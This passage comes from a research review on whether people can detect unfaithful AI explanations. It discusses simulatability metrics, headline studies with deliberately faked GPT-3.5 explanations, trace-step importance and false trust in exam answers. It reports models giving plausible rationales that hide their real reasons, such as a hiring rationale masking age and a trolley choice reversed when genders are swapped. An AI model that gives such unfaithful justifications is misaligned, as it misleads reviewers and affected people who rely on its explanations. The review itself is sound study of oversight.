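Perfectly consistent raters would therefore have raised the correlation only to about 0.02 or 0.03. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.02 means that the higher-rated of two explanations is also the more precise one in 50.6% of pairs. On the same assumption, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.388 would agree on which explanation is better in 63% of pairs, so the raters agreed more often than chance, but what they agreed on was almost useless for predicting the model.

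Measured precision is noisy too, and the correction above doesn't account for that. If only six related questions are usable, an explanation with a true precision of 0.8 will often score 0.67 or 1.0 by luck. But even if just a quarter of the variation in measured precision were real, correcting for this as well would only double the Pearson figure to 0.039, which is still tiny.

A bigger concern is that the correlation for each question rests on only four explanations. Even if ratings and precision were unrelated, it could fall almost anywhere between −1 and 1, so only an average over many questions is informative. Chen and colleagues report that average without a margin of error. With 400 questions, for example, its standard error would be about 0.03. The study could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one.

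The four explanations were also fairly similar in quality. If the researchers had included the forced explanations, raters would probably have marked them down for defending wrong answers, and the correlation would have risen. The study found that ratings did not separate better explanations from worse ones among a model's ordinary explanations, the kind reviewers usually see.

### Ten edited applications

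The invented hiring case shows how a higher-rated rationale can have lower precision. Suppose the model gives two rationales for rejecting the 1988 graduate. Reviewers give 4.6 out of 5 to the first, "The role involves managing people, and the application shows no experience of leading a team." They give 1.9 to the second, "Degree year 1988. Old year bad, new year good, rest matters less." The auditor then prepares ten edited applications. One group of readers predicts the model's decisions on them from the first rationale, and another group uses the second.

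| Edited applications | Prediction from the polished rationale | Prediction from the clumsy rationale | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with an old degree and team leadership | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 2 with a recent degree and no leadership | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 2 with an old degree and no leadership | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 3 with a recent degree and team leadership | Accept | Accept | Accept |
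| 1 with a recent degree and team leadership, but without a licence the job requires | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The polished rationale predicts five decisions correctly, for a precision of 0.5, and the clumsy one predicts nine, for a precision of 0.9. The clumsy rationale is incomplete because it omits the licence, but it predicts the model's decisions much better.

Its whole advantage comes from the four applications in the first two rows. If the auditor had tested only the other six, both rationales would have scored 5 out of 6. A precision score therefore depends on which counterfactuals the researchers choose. If the stated reason and the real one predict the same answers on all of them, the score will make the stated reason look better than it is.

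In one experiment, stiffly worded explanations were more useful than fluent ones for predicting models' answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages and used a separate method to find the sentence that most influenced each answer. For one type of explanation, they put that sentence into a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on it. For another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as a more fluent sentence. GPT-5-mini then predicted the models' answers to other questions about the passage. The template raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, and the fluent version by about 2. The rewriting may have removed useful detail that the better prose did not make up for. Nobody rated either version for plausibility.

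A prompt can improve an explanation's appearance while making it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained each decision by editing the input in a way meant to reverse the decision. When the prompt used a rationale to guide the edits, they became smaller and closer to the evidence that people would pick out, but less likely to reverse the decision. Larger models did better on both counts, so the two properties do not always conflict.

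### What readers learn from an explanation

A precision of 80% does not show that an explanation helps, because a reader might do nearly as well without it. Chen and colleagues did not test readers without explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

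The effect varied with the type of follow-up question. Accuracy fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5 and rose by 6 on questions that added background facts. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. In other cases a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Here too, the explanation affected readers' impressions far more than their knowledge of the model, although confidence in a prediction is not the same as a plausibility rating.

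Language models gained much more than people from the same kind of explanation. In the same study, explanations improved a strong model's predictions by about 15 points and a weaker model's by about 31. Part of the difference may be that the models, unlike people, could decline to guess when they had no explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Studies that replace human readers with models may therefore overstate what a human reviewer would learn.

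How well explanations predict behaviour also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered patients' questions, and explained what it had treated as important. The researchers broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many reappeared when the model handled a similar article or patient. For news, 81% to 89% of the points reappeared, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

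Some of the medical shortfall may be measurement error, because the software split medical explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news. But when the researchers gave the model its original explanation before it answered the new question, precision rose to 100%, so the model could follow its stated reasons but often didn't unless it was shown them.

### Whether newer models' explanations help

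Two 2026 studies of more recent models reached opposite conclusions about whether explanations help readers predict a model's behavior. Both used language models as the readers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February, tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Most of the profiles came from real records, and each counterfactual was another profile that differed in at most two features. The researchers chose this method partly because the related questions in Chen and colleagues' study could test a model's knowledge instead of its explanation. In one, the reader learns that the model's estimate of a pea's weight is about 1 gram and must predict whether the model will say a pea balances a dollar bill, but the answer also depends on the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

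Five models, four of them also among the 18, predicted each decision with and without the explanation. The study reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalised gain is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models.

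Only part of that gain comes from information about the model. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a small edit to change the model's decision, and reading an explanation roughly halved that error for three of the five predictors. The researchers also substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Other models' explanations therefore provided most of the benefit, even though they could only explain why someone might give that answer. The remaining difference of about 4 percentage points is the best evidence that the explanations revealed something particular to the model that wrote them. The advantage was similar or smaller in the other families.

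In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a test on odder behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* An AI agent read models' responses to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, picked out surprising ones, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 runs, and its reasoning trace cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 runs.

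The researchers then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain surprising behaviours of their own. Five predictor models judged whether particular edits would change the behaviour. They did no better with the explanations than with the original conversation alone. Training the models on explanations that the agent had worked out did not reliably help either. After training, the models' explanations improved the weaker predictors' accuracy but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

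The choice of models cannot easily explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72% to 80% in the February study but had no effect in the August study. The August study switched off Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning, but the February study found gains even for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason that way.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of the tasks. A patient profile has only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones will cover most of the possible edits. An open-ended prompt can change in far more ways, and an explanation may not address the change that matters. The August study also selected surprising behaviours, for which an ordinary-sounding reason is most likely to be wrong. Its predictors also had more information without the explanation, because they saw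 the model's full written response, while the February predictors saw only its decision.

Stronger predictors may also have less to gain. In the February study, the predictor that was least accurate without explanations gained 11.9 points from them, and the most accurate gained 4.8. This cannot fully account for the results, because in the August study even the weaker predictors gained nothing from the untrained explanations.

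Automated hiring can resemble either task. If a model rejects an applicant for lacking a required licence, the case is like the February profiles, and the model's explanation may well help a reader predict similar decisions. If the rejection depends on the applicant's graduation year, the case is more like the choice of *Phineas and Ferb*, where the stated reason sounds sensible but few readers would think to check for the actual cause.

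Neither study asked people to rate the explanations, so neither can refute the near-zero correlation that Chen and colleagues found or show that ratings measure faithfulness. Some explanations were also very misleading, despite the average gain in February. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in between 6% and 15% of the tests. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

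## Whether readers can spot false justifications and decisive steps

Researchers can have a model misstate its reasons, then test directly whether readers judge those explanations to be worse than honest ones.

### Headlines with false explanations

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a newspaper headline with the help of an assistant. Each participant read a short extract from an article and then 11 suggested headlines in random order. Eight of the headlines came with an explanation by GPT-3.5.

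Some explanations came before the headline and others after it. Some referred to the same journalist's earlier headlines. One suggestion came with no reasons, only an opening line about having thought deeply and considered many possibilities.

Two of the explanations were false by design. For one, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write a headline and then "a completely fake explanation" that differed from the logic it had followed. For the other, they supplied articles unrelated to the extract and told the model to give a fake explanation that referred to those articles.

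Participants first rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 on three statements: that it made sense, that it helped them decide on a headline, and that they trusted the assistant. They then saw some of the suggestions again in small groups and ranked the suggestions within each group by trustworthiness. Afterwards they repeated the whole task with a second article.

The suggestions received similar ratings in every style, averaging close to 4. The differences between styles were not statistically significant for competence (p = 0.86), usefulness (p = 0.92) or trust (p = 0.60). These p-values mean that if style had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 60% to 92% of the time.

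In the rankings, however, participants placed the false explanation below the ordinary ones in both groups that included one. They still ranked a headline with a false explanation above the one that came with only the line about deep thought. This may be partly because they disliked the line itself, which participants mentioned in their comments as a reason for distrust.

### Why the ratings missed what the rankings found

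Someone who would rate two explanations 4 out of 5 still has to put one first when ranking them. If most people lean slightly the same way, the result will be highly statistically significant. The test measures how consistently people order the explanations, not how much more they trust the one they rank first.

Alternatively, a false explanation may look odd only beside a better one. A reader may accept an explanation that refers to an earlier article until they see another that refers to a more relevant one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two accounts, but under either, a person who sees only one explanation gets little warning that it is false.

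A recruiter screening applications is in that position. The participants had more help even when they were rating, because they read 11 suggestions for the same extract in a row and could compare them from memory, while the recruiter's next rationale is about a different applicant.

An employer could recreate the comparison by asking the model for several rationales for the same rejection, but the recruiter would then pick the most convincing one, which may not be the most faithful. In the experiment, the researchers could interpret a low rank because they knew which explanations the model was instructed to falsify.

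The missing difference in the ratings does not prove that people trusted every style equally. Each style received about 198 ratings per statement, two from each participant. If ratings typically varied by about 1 point (their standard deviation), and if they were independent, the standard error of the difference between two styles would be

√(1/198 + 1/198) ≈ 0.10

It would be easy to miss a true difference of 0.2 points, but not one of a whole point. The false explanations may therefore have slightly reduced trust in the assistant, but a reviewer would struggle to act on such a small difference.

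A more serious limit is that nobody measured whether the ordinary explanations were faithful. Sharma and colleagues assumed that they reflected the model's reasoning, and name this as a key limitation. The study compares these explanations with ones the model was told to falsify, but some of the ordinary explanations may be just as unfaithful. If most of them were, the similar ratings would not show that readers had failed to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because the two groups would have differed little in faithfulness.

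The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of one of the 11 suggestions. The main table lists it as a second GPT-3.5 headline without an explanation, but the appendix describes it as the headline the journalist had published. If the appendix is right, people rated a professional's headline about the same as GPT-3.5's, which might mean that the model's headlines were good or that the scale was too coarse to show a difference.

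### Finding the sentence that mattered

Readers who cannot pick out a false explanation might still be able to identify the decisive steps in a reasoning trace. A 2025 experiment tested this on 80 people with 50 multiple-choice questions. It checked whether they could identify links between sentences that the researchers had already established by intervening on the model, rather than asking them to rate anything.

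The traces came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving grade-school maths problems. The researchers counted an earlier sentence as crucial to a later one if removing it, while keeping the others, led the model to write a substantially different sentence at the later point.

Take a problem about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and suppose that the trace goes like this:

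1. The runner does 3 sprints in each session.
2. There are 3 sessions a week.
3. Each sprint is 60 metres long.
4. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 sprints a week.
5. So the total is 9 × 60 = 540 metres.

The reader has to say which of sentences 1 to 4 was crucial to sentence 5. Without sentence 4, the model might instead write "3 × 60 = 180 metres per session", in which case sentence 4 is the right answer. A reader might choose sentence 3 because sentence 5 uses the number 60, but the model could write sentence 5 without sentence 3, since the problem itself gives the length of a sprint.

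Participants also saw a hint that ordinary reviewers don't get, which showed how the later sentence would begin if the crucial one were missing. Even so, they chose correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did those who expected to do well. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer did not help.

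Accuracy depended more on the model that wrote the trace than on the reader. It was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen figure is below chance, so something in those traces led readers to the wrong sentences more often than guessing would have.

Agreement between readers did not reliably show that they were right either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of the 25 (40%). (The study's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible because 42% of 25 is not a whole number.) An organisation that treats agreement among several reviewers as a sign that they have understood a trace could be wrong more often than right.

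### From a changed sentence to a changed answer

A sentence can be crucial to the next one without affecting the decision, which is what a rejected applicant cares about. In the sprint example, a model that lost sentence 4 would work out 180 metres per session, multiply by 3 and still get 540. Sentence 4 would count as crucial under the removal test even though the answer didn't depend on it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the final answer instead. They stopped a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer that it had originally given. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is what they call the step's advantage:

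advantage = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two steps about possible mistakes, which look almost equally important in the text. The first was about the set-up of the problem, and the chance of the model's final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of a particular point and identified a sign error. The chance rose from about 52% to 94%, giving that step an advantage of 0.42.

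Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in maths answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, qualified. Answers to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one such step, while answers to easy problems did so less often. The easy problems included GSM8K, the set of grade-school questions used in the removal experiment, so many of the links that participants in that experiment failed to find may not have affected the answer.

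The 29% is still relevant, because people who read a trace as an account of how the model worked should be able to see which lines depend on which. The arithmetic was also easy enough for them to do themselves, which should have helped. But the task does not look much like screening applicants. In a maths solution, each line uses earlier ones, whereas a rationale for rejecting an applicant more often lists several considerations side by side, and the reviewer wants to know which of them decided the outcome.

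In a test closer to this question, Du and colleagues gave 100 accounts of personal conflicts to Qwen3-1.7B and asked it to judge who was at fault. By strong consensus, the storyteller was in the wrong in every account. Adding a cue that suggested the storyteller was not to blame raised the share of cases in which the model sided with the storyteller from 37% to 95%. The share of reasoning traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

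In most of the cued cases, the answer was already close to certain when the reasoning began, so no sentence in the trace made any real difference, including any that mentioned the cue. If a graduation year settled a rejection in the same way, a reviewer who searched the trace for the decisive consideration would not find it. However, the test used one very small model, and larger ones may rely less on such cues.

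A step can have zero advantage and still affect the answer. A strong model working through a logical formula might reach the right answer from any point in its trace, because it would always write the necessary calculation. Each step would then have an advantage of zero, even though replacing it with a different step could have led to a wrong answer. The removal test and the advantage measure capture different properties of a step, and a reviewer may have reason to use either.

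Du and colleagues tested whether language models, rather than people, could find the consequential steps by reading. Models without special training were poor at it. Models trained for the task did much better, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that these trained models ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in right ones. Part of that gap may be because the consequential step in wrong answers was often the one that gave the answer, which made it easy to find. This pattern suggests that the model that wrote the answer had made it up at the end.

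### Explanations of hate-speech decisions

Aziz (2026) asked people to rate faithfulness directly in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis at LUT University in Finland. Eight participants read 100 social media posts that a program had checked for hate speech. They saw four versions of each decision: the label alone from BERT, an older and smaller language model; an explanation by a GPT model working alone; a GPT explanation of BERT's label; and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. Participants rated every version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, giving 9,600 ratings in total.

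Readers rated all three kinds of GPT explanation well above the bare label. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. Chen and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between plausibility ratings and precision. Adding SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not make readers any better at telling which explanations were faithful.

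The measure of true faithfulness is a problem because it came from *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of posts in which human annotators had marked the words that justified their own labels. An explanation counted as faithful if it matched those words. This measure is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to grading a model's explanations against people's. *HateXplain* itself treats a match with the marked words as plausibility, and its main test of faithfulness is comprehensiveness, the effect of deleting the words that an explanation names.

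*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same division and shows that the model that does best on one measure may not do best on the other. Of the models trained on these posts, the one whose highlighted words best matched the annotators' scored 0.557 for the match and 0.380 on the deletion test. Another model had the best deletion score, 0.479, but scored only 0.141 for the match. The annotators did not agree closely with one another on which words mattered, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

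The thesis shows that eight people's ratings did not follow the words other people had chosen. It leaves open whether those eight could have recognised an explanation that was faithful to the model. When GPT explained BERT's label without SHAP scores, it had no information about how BERT had reached that label, so its explanation could be faithful only by chance.

A second finding does not depend on that measure. When the classification was wrong, participants' trust was still 96% to 98% of what it was when the classification was right, even though they had the post in front of them and could have judged it for themselves.

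### When random highlights lowered trust

An earlier study of offensive language, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), found that readers do sometimes react to an unfaithful explanation. It analysed answers from 286 people who had acted as moderators for a company's social media pages. Each participant saw 15 tweets labelled by one of three classifiers, whose accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the label, some on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

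Unlike the thesis, this study checked faithfulness on the classifiers themselves. The researchers cut each tweet down to its highlighted words and ran the classifier again. For the 76% classifier, the faithful highlights always reproduced the original label, and the random ones did so 77% of the time. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about trust, with these average scores out of 5:

| Accuracy of the classifier | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
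|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights made people trust the 76% classifier less and feel that they understood it less (2.9, against 3.8 with faithful highlights). With the other two classifiers, reported trust was about the same for both kinds of highlight. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that with the 76% classifier the nonsensical highlights added to the effect of its three or four visible mistakes. The 97% classifier made hardly any mistakes, so people had less reason to examine its highlights closely, and people already had so little trust in the 3% classifier that random highlights could hardly lower it.

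People's behavior did not always match what they reported. They had first labelled the same tweets without the system, so the researchers could see when it changed their minds. With the 97% classifier, people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases when the highlights were faithful, 17% when they were random and 6% when there were none. Such a classifier gives each person only about one chance to be misled, and the researchers call this measure ambiguous. Still, the result suggests that a faithful explanation can also make a wrong decision more persuasive.

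The random highlights were implausible as well as unfaithful. Four words drawn at random from a tweet will often include some that could not make anything offensive, and a reader can see that without knowing how the classifier works. Papenmeier and colleagues leave it to later research to test explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful, which is the kind language models write.

### What gives a bad explanation away

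People are good at finding some faults in a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and factual problems. Each error was a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants looked for them in solutions with different layouts, four of which appear here:

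| Layout of the solution | Preferred by | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Each participant judged each layout once in this task, so every percentage rests on a few dozen answers at most. The rows are also harder to compare because only the last two layouts had planted errors in factual problems. But the layout that most people preferred was far from the best for finding errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best layout for locating an error, and it led to the most false alarms.

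Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. Agreement between participants was 0.30 for the plain steps, on the same kind of scale as before, and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across all the layouts. Nobody established which step had mattered most, so these figures measure consensus, not accuracy. Even with the layout in which readers found almost every error, they agreed little on which step was most important.

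A reader can check a calculation by repeating it and a premise by looking at the problem, and can see bad logic in the text itself. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* reports an experiment with 589 people and news headlines. AI-generated explanations that argued for a falsehood were more persuasive than honest ones, but people found the logically invalid ones less credible. These explanations deceived people about the news, not about a model's reasons, but someone reading a rationale can notice invalid logic in the same way.

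In the invented hiring case, reviewers could catch a reason that contradicted the application, had nothing to do with the job or did not support a rejection. But if the applicant has led no team, "no team leadership" would pass all three checks even though it was not the actual reason for the rejection. An employer that discards every rationale its reviewers object to will therefore still keep the fabrications that fit the application.

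## Accepting wrong exam answers after reading an explanation

People who cannot check an answer themselves have little to go on except the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put people in that position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by showing them a model's answers to hard exam problems. The experiment measures how well people judge whether the answers are correct, but one of its questions is also relevant to faithfulness.

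### Problems too hard to check

The maths, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Four of the eight were. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

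The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer and R1's trace in full.
- **Summary:** the answer and a short summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Makers of leading commercial models show users something similar.
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer and up to 250 words arguing that it was correct. The writer was DeepSeek V3, a different model, which had R1's answer but not its trace.
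- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer and two passages by V3, one giving reasons why it might be correct and the other why it might be incorrect.

In one problem, R1 correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. V3 argues for this answer by explaining that a symmetry removes an awkward exponential term, leaving an integral that standard calculus can solve. Its argument against the answer lists mistakes that would have given a different result, such as a sign error that gives π²/4 + 2, but includes no claim that R1 made any of them. A reader who noticed how weak these objections were could have taken that as a sign that the answer was right.

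### What "false trust" counts

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Condition | Answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

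According to the paper's introduction, traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in its own figures the answer-only group had the highest false trust. The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

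False trust also does not measure how often people accept a wrong answer. Someone who accepts all eight answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust of 50%, and so does someone who accepts only two answers, one of them wrong.

The rate at which people accepted wrong answers, w, follows from two other figures in the paper. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all their judgements that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected:

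accuracy = (recall + 1 − w) / 2

w = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the answer-only group, w is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%.

| Condition | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% |
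| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% |

The paper also reports w directly, as "misjudgment", with slightly different values of 54.2%, 54.0%, 51.0%, 58.0% and 46.9%, in the same order. These percentages are consistent with counting one more participant in every condition except the two-sided one.

### Whether explanations persuade regardless of correctness

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. For traces, the increases were 15 and 2 points. The paper concludes that both are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. If that were the whole effect, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen about equally.

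The paper also describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read traces were just as accurate. On problems that participants said they could not solve, the trace group was most accurate, at 58.9%, compared with 56.7% for the two-sided group and 46.7% for the answer-only group.

The sample is too small to show that explanations were informative either. In the paper's direct count, people accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 52 of 96 without one. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to 18. For right answers, the difference is about 14 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 27. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat each person's eight judgements as independent. The results are compatible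 with explanations that persuade equally whether the answer is right or wrong, and with explanations that mostly help.

The paper's significance tests do not settle the matter, because they compare each condition with the two-sided one. None compares traces or one-sided explanations with no explanation. Of the 12 tests on people's judgements, two were significant:

- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017).
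- The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with two-sided explanations (p = 0.032).

Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. Simpler comparisons in the same appendix give intervals that include zero for both. Two-sided explanations did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation (p = 0.156). The two-sided and answer-only groups each accepted 110 of 192 answers, of which 65 were right in the two-sided group and 58 in the answer-only group. The apparent benefit over no explanation therefore comes from accepting seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones.

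### Larger experiments on agreement with a model

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people and general-knowledge questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Again, half the model's answers were wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

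As in the exam study, the increase was larger for right answers, though not significantly. Average accuracy therefore rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though people caught fewer of the model's mistakes. The explanations may therefore help someone looking up a fact but hinder a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones.

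Source links and visible contradictions both helped people resist wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues replaced the explanation with links to sources, agreement with wrong answers was 68.2%. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of the continent's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Agreement was 69.7% for the self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% for the consistent ones, which fits the earlier evidence that readers can catch faults visible in the text.

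*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) further supports the claim that explanations persuade regardless of correctness. In the experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

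Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the extremely persuasive version had less effect, and its exaggerated language may have put people off. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned after each case whether they had been correct. People who review real decisions often do not get this feedback.

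### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can also help people reject wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5's explanations raised the students' rate of agreeing with its right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and their rate of correcting its wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%.

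The likely reason is that an LSAT question contains the argument it asks about, so a reader can compare the explanation with it. Readers are less able to do this with visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations for such puzzles raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. However, the experiments also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues caution that they cannot isolate the effect of the task.

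Arguing both sides is another way to give readers something to check, but it can make them less accurate. In a fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that two-sided explanations improved people's accuracy when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the one-sided explanation was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more favourable results for claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate between AI advisers than after hearing one adviser argue for a randomly chosen answer, though that single adviser was wrong half the time.

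The exam study shows the same trade-off. By its direct count, people accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but they also accepted right answers 6 points less often. If those rates held for a more accurate model, one-sided explanations would give better overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 64% of the time, though people would still catch more errors with two-sided explanations.

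### Ratings of how the model reached its answer

All these experiments compare people's judgements with the right answers, so they measure correctness, not faithfulness. Palod and colleagues came closer to faithfulness by asking participants, after each judgement, whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces.

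The most highly rated explanations came from V3, which had never seen R1's reasoning. V3 may sometimes have described R1's method by coincidence. On the integral, for example, it used the same symmetry and calculus as R1's trace. But when R1 was wrong, V3 still had to argue that the answer was correct, without knowing what mistake R1 had made. Traces can be unfaithful too, and their low ratings may reflect how hard they are to read, since they are long and repetitive. Still, people often felt that they understood R1's process after reading an explanation from a model that had no information about it.

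The ratings were also poor evidence of correctness. The paper's percentages imply the following split between right and wrong answers:

| Condition | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong | Wrong answers accepted if rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted if rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
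| Summary | 66% | 62% | 71% | 18% |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 84% | 22% |

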